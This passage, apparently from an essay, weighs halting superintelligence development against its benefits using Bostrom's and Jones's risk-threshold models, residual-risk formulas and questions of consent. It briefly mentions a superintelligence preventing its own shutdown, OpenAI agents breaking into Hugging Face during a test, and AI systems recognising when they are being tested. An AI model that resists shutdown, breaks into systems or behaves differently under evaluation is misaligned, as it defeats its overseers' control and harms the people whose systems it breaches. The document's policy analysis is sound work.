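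These precautions help as long as people can still shut the system down. They offer much less protection against a superintelligence that could prevent a shutdown, and in that case even the comparison with SDI is too optimistic. If the United States had kept its other defences, a failed shield would have left it facing the same missiles as before, whereas building a superintelligence that escaped control would create a new threat.

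## Weighing a halt against a risk that cannot reach zero

If nobody can make a superintelligence perfectly safe, the decision to build one depends partly on what people would gain if it worked. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction those gains could justify, and their answers range from under 2% to 97%. The gap comes from how they value longer and richer lives, not from the impossibility results that Turing and Rice proved.

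### The break-even risk

Suppose a superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability *r* and otherwise works. Let *B* be what people gain if it works and *L* what they lose in a catastrophe, both compared with never building it. On average, building beats never building if

(1 − *r*)*B* > *rL*, which means *r* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the gain and the loss are equally large, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it is 1%.

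Someone who refuses any risk above zero is therefore treating the loss as infinitely larger than the gain, or the gain as worthless. The impossibility results don't support either judgement. They imply at most that the risk *r* is above zero, and building AI might still be worthwhile if *r* is one in a million or a terrible idea if it is one in five.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects Yampolskiy's and Hunt's comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. His simplest model makes four assumptions:

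- Without superintelligence, people now alive have 40 years left on average.
- If it works, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them 1,400 years on average.
- If it fails, everyone dies immediately.
- Only people now alive count, and each year of life is worth the same.

The gain is then 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If a working superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

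The arithmetic is right, but the 97% depends heavily on valuing a year in the thirteenth century of someone's life as much as next year. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He also repeats the calculation with each future year valued 3% less than the year before. The 40 years then count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, which lowers the threshold to 44%.

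Bostrom's main interest is in when to launch. He assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year, and he looks for the delay that gives people the longest lives on average. These are some of his results without the 3% discount:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
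| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.9 years |

Waiting has a downside in this model because one person in 40 dies each year. When research is fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is little reason to wait longer. When it is very slow, the risk hardly changes while people die. The best waiting time is longest when research speed is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

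A more detailed version of the model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before launching it. The weakness of this version is its assumption that all the risk from AI arrives at launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a more capable system might do far worse while its developers were still studying it.

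Bostrom does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, and AI could then advance explosively once it ended. A halt would also have to survive competition between countries, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest can favour a moratorium when a country would lose more from an uncontrolled superintelligence than it would gain from winning the race.

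### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first models the benefit of AI as higher consumption rather than longer life. In this model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off and chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

Economists estimate from the risks people accept that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. By that estimate, a 1% chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so people should use it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because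 the 1% risk is then as bad as losing the 10% they gain.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is also 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, so they should never switch the AI on.

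Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's because people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. It gives these thresholds:

| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, and half as many deaths | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The threshold is only 7.1%, even with infinite wealth, because each doubling is assumed to add half as much as the last. Under that assumption, no amount of money can make a year of life more than a sixth better than an average American's year today. That limit alone would put the threshold at 14%, but ordinary economic growth would eventually deliver about half of the gain anyway, which lowers the threshold to 7%.

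Longer life changes the result much more than wealth does. When Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the threshold for *γ* = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Bostrom gets 97% largely because he assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

In both models, medicine is the best reason to take the risk. Yampolskiy's preference for narrow AI therefore matters more than his theorems, because if specialised tools could provide most of the same cures, *B* would shrink and waiting would be easier to justify. Bostrom's figures support this. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate has already fallen to that of healthy 20-year-olds.

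### How much safety a delay buys

In Bostrom's models, research can bring the risk as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough time. People who cite impossibility results usually think that some residual risk will always remain. A simple formula can include it. Let the risk after *t* years of delay be

*r*(*t*) = *r*<sub>∞</sub> + (*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>∞</sub>)e<sup>−*kt*</sup>

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the risk today, *r*<sub>∞</sub> is the residual risk and *k* measures how fast research works. Suppose the risk is 20% today, the residual risk is 5% and *k* is 0.1. After ten years of delay the risk is about 10.5%, after 20 years it is 7%, and after 30 it is 5.7%. It never falls below 5%.

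Whether such a delay should end depends on the threshold. Someone with a threshold of 10% would consider building better than a permanent ban after 11 years. Someone with a threshold of 1% never would, because the residual risk is five times that threshold. If the residual risk were 0.1%, someone with the 1% threshold could accept building after about 31 years.

The theorems imply at most that *r*<sub>∞</sub> is above zero. Even that reading is generous, because a risk that halves every year never reaches zero but gets arbitrarily close to it. The case for a permanent ban depends on whether the residual risk is, say, 5% or one in a billion, and nothing in Turing's or Rice's work determines which.

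Adding a residual risk to Bostrom's model also changes the best delay little. With a starting risk of 50% and *k* at 0.1, people should wait about 9.5 years if the risk can approach zero, and 8.9 years if it can't fall below 5%. In either case they would launch at a risk of about 20%, before the residual risk mattered much. With a starting risk of 20% and the same 5% floor, they should not wait at all. The first year of delay would lower the risk by 1.4 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have saved four fifths of them.

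Many readers will take that last result as a reason to distrust a calculation that counts only the years of people now alive, and they may be right. But they would be objecting to Bostrom's values, and the objection would apply just as much if perfect safety were possible.

Jones accepts that delay may be worthwhile while research is lowering the risk. He suggests that his thresholds apply once the risk can fall no further, so they should be compared with the residual risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to allow pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, reported that some pauses were worthwhile.

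For a regulator, the speed of research may matter more than the residual risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a government that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that rivals can't catch up. In his main example, the most advanced model carries 57 times the risk the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if companies devote all their computing power to safety, so the research would take at least 17 months, and the government has 30. If research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

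This is also an impossibility result, but it is more useful to a legislator than Rice's theorem because it identifies something to find out, namely how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured this. Gan bases his figures on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as a scenario rather than estimates.

### If research cannot lower the risk

Some advocates think that control is impossible in principle, so safety research is nearly useless. This is a much stronger claim than that some risk will always remain. If they are right, *k* in the formula is zero and the risk stays at *r*<sub>0</sub> however long people wait.

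A temporary pause gains no safety in that case, so waiting ten years doesn't change whether the gamble is worth taking. The top row of Bostrom's table illustrates this, since its only answers are "launch at once" and "never launch". With the 3% discount, "never" begins somewhere between a 20% and a 50% risk instead of near 97%, but a pause still isn't the best choice at any starting risk.

Strict impossibility therefore undercuts demands for a pause, such as Hunt's. It leaves a choice between a permanent ban and accepting the risk, but doesn't settle which is right. A permanent ban would be right if an uncontrollable superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, but most risk thresholds would allow one that had only a one-in-a-million chance of harming people.

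Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid this problem. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building one eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped to work out how. A long moratorium is best supported by their combination of beliefs, that the risk is enormous and that people can reduce it.

A pause might still have other uses. A commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a LessWrong post from before ChatGPT, suggested that near-certainty that alignment is impossible would justify bans "to buy us time". The commenter wanted the time partly to find ways to survive unaligned AI, perhaps in an underground bunker or on Mars, which is consistent with assuming that alignment research would fail.

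A better reason to pause is that research might measure a risk that it can't reduce. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, and the threshold for building is 10%. The average is 20%, so people who had to decide now should not build. If a five-year pause would reveal the true figure, they should pause, because there is an even chance that they could then build at a risk of 1%. Bostrom models such tests and finds that they always help on average, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by preventing a reckless one. In his model, tests become easier to trust as safety work advances, but current AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

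### Infinite losses

Some people object to the whole calculation because they consider extinction infinitely bad. If *L* is infinite, the threshold is zero, and no benefit could justify even the smallest risk.

Halting AI development also carries some chance of extinction, because a pandemic or nuclear war that a superintelligence could have prevented might kill everyone. If any chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad, then building and halting are both infinitely bad, and an expected-value calculation can't rank them.

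Jones's model has the opposite problem. If *γ* is 1 or less, infinite consumption is infinitely good, and people should accept any risk short of certain death to get it. He finds this unappealing and prefers values of *γ* that keep the benefit finite. Anyone who rejects this argument for building AI should be equally suspicious of arguments for a halt that rest on an infinite loss.

A more sensible version of the same concern is to choose whichever path gives humanity the best chance of survival. In the earlier example, the starting risk is 20%, the residual risk is 5% and *k* is 0.1. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and a working superintelligence would remove them, the best delay is about 28 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to 5.9%. Waiting longer would add more risk from other dangers than it would remove from AI.

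On these assumptions a permanent ban does worse, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over 1,000 years. The ban would do better if people found other ways to greatly reduce those dangers. The 0.1% is invented, but the example shows that even someone who cares only about extinction needs to compare two risks.

### Future generations

The same starting point led to an immediate launch when only the lifespans of people now alive counted, and to a 28-year wait when only humanity's survival counted. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right for the sake of future people if the delays made extinction less likely, but he left that question out of the 2026 paper.

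One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected on LessWrong that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. This is a strong objection to basing policy on the paper alone. In another comment, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible one.

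Jones points out that, for an individual, a certainty that 10% of people will die is as dangerous as a 10% chance that everyone will. The two count equally in his model and in Bostrom's simplest one. But only the 10% chance that everyone dies could end humanity, and Jones acknowledges that people who consider that worse may want lower thresholds.

Giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, it lowers the threshold for infinite wealth with *γ* = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% figure depends on treating a larger population as a benefit in itself, which many people reject. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was similarly surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be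 a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people would accept more risk.

The case for strict safety rules doesn't depend on giving full weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving full weight to all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by those now alive, which no democratic government could demand. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. This supports heavy investment in safety, which is a much weaker conclusion than that AI development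 should halt.

### Consent

Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence, whereas a patient chooses whether to have an operation. Another LessWrong reader complained that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, the operation seems to take place whenever a social planner decides it should. Bostrom answered that people can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide.

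The answer is fair, but it relies on averages, and people's interests conflict. Bostrom reckons that old, sick and poor people should want an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones also expects poorer people to accept more risk, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, doesn't fit this pattern. In *Full speed ahead*, his reply to Bostrom, he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

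A ban also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the gamble, so neither choice can have unanimous consent. People may die waiting under a mistaken moratorium, but the survivors can end it, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a good reason to require something like the strong public support called for in the Statement on Superintelligence before anyone builds superintelligence, and it would apply equally if a proof of safety were available.

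### Probabilities nobody can estimate

All these calculations depend on *r*, which nobody knows. Gan lists a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The AI Futures Project puts the risk from a full-speed rush at 75%. The speed of research is just as uncertain. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), changing one judgement about how much a year's pause would help nearly doubled the estimated productivity of safety research.

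A decision doesn't always require a precise figure. On any of these estimates, someone whose threshold is 1% can reject building now, and someone who accepts Bostrom's 97% would prefer building to a permanent ban. The disagreement about probability matters most to people whose thresholds lie in between, as most of Jones's do. They have a reason to prefer a narrower form of the precautionary principle, or to look for policies that don't depend on a single estimate.

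*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) develops a policy of the second kind. Developers learn about a technology both by building it and by waiting, and holding back now preserves the option of stopping later. The paper proves, within its model, that a regulator can do well by adjusting the permitted pace as evidence arrives, even without knowing how developers learn. It also describes the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The paper came out in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.
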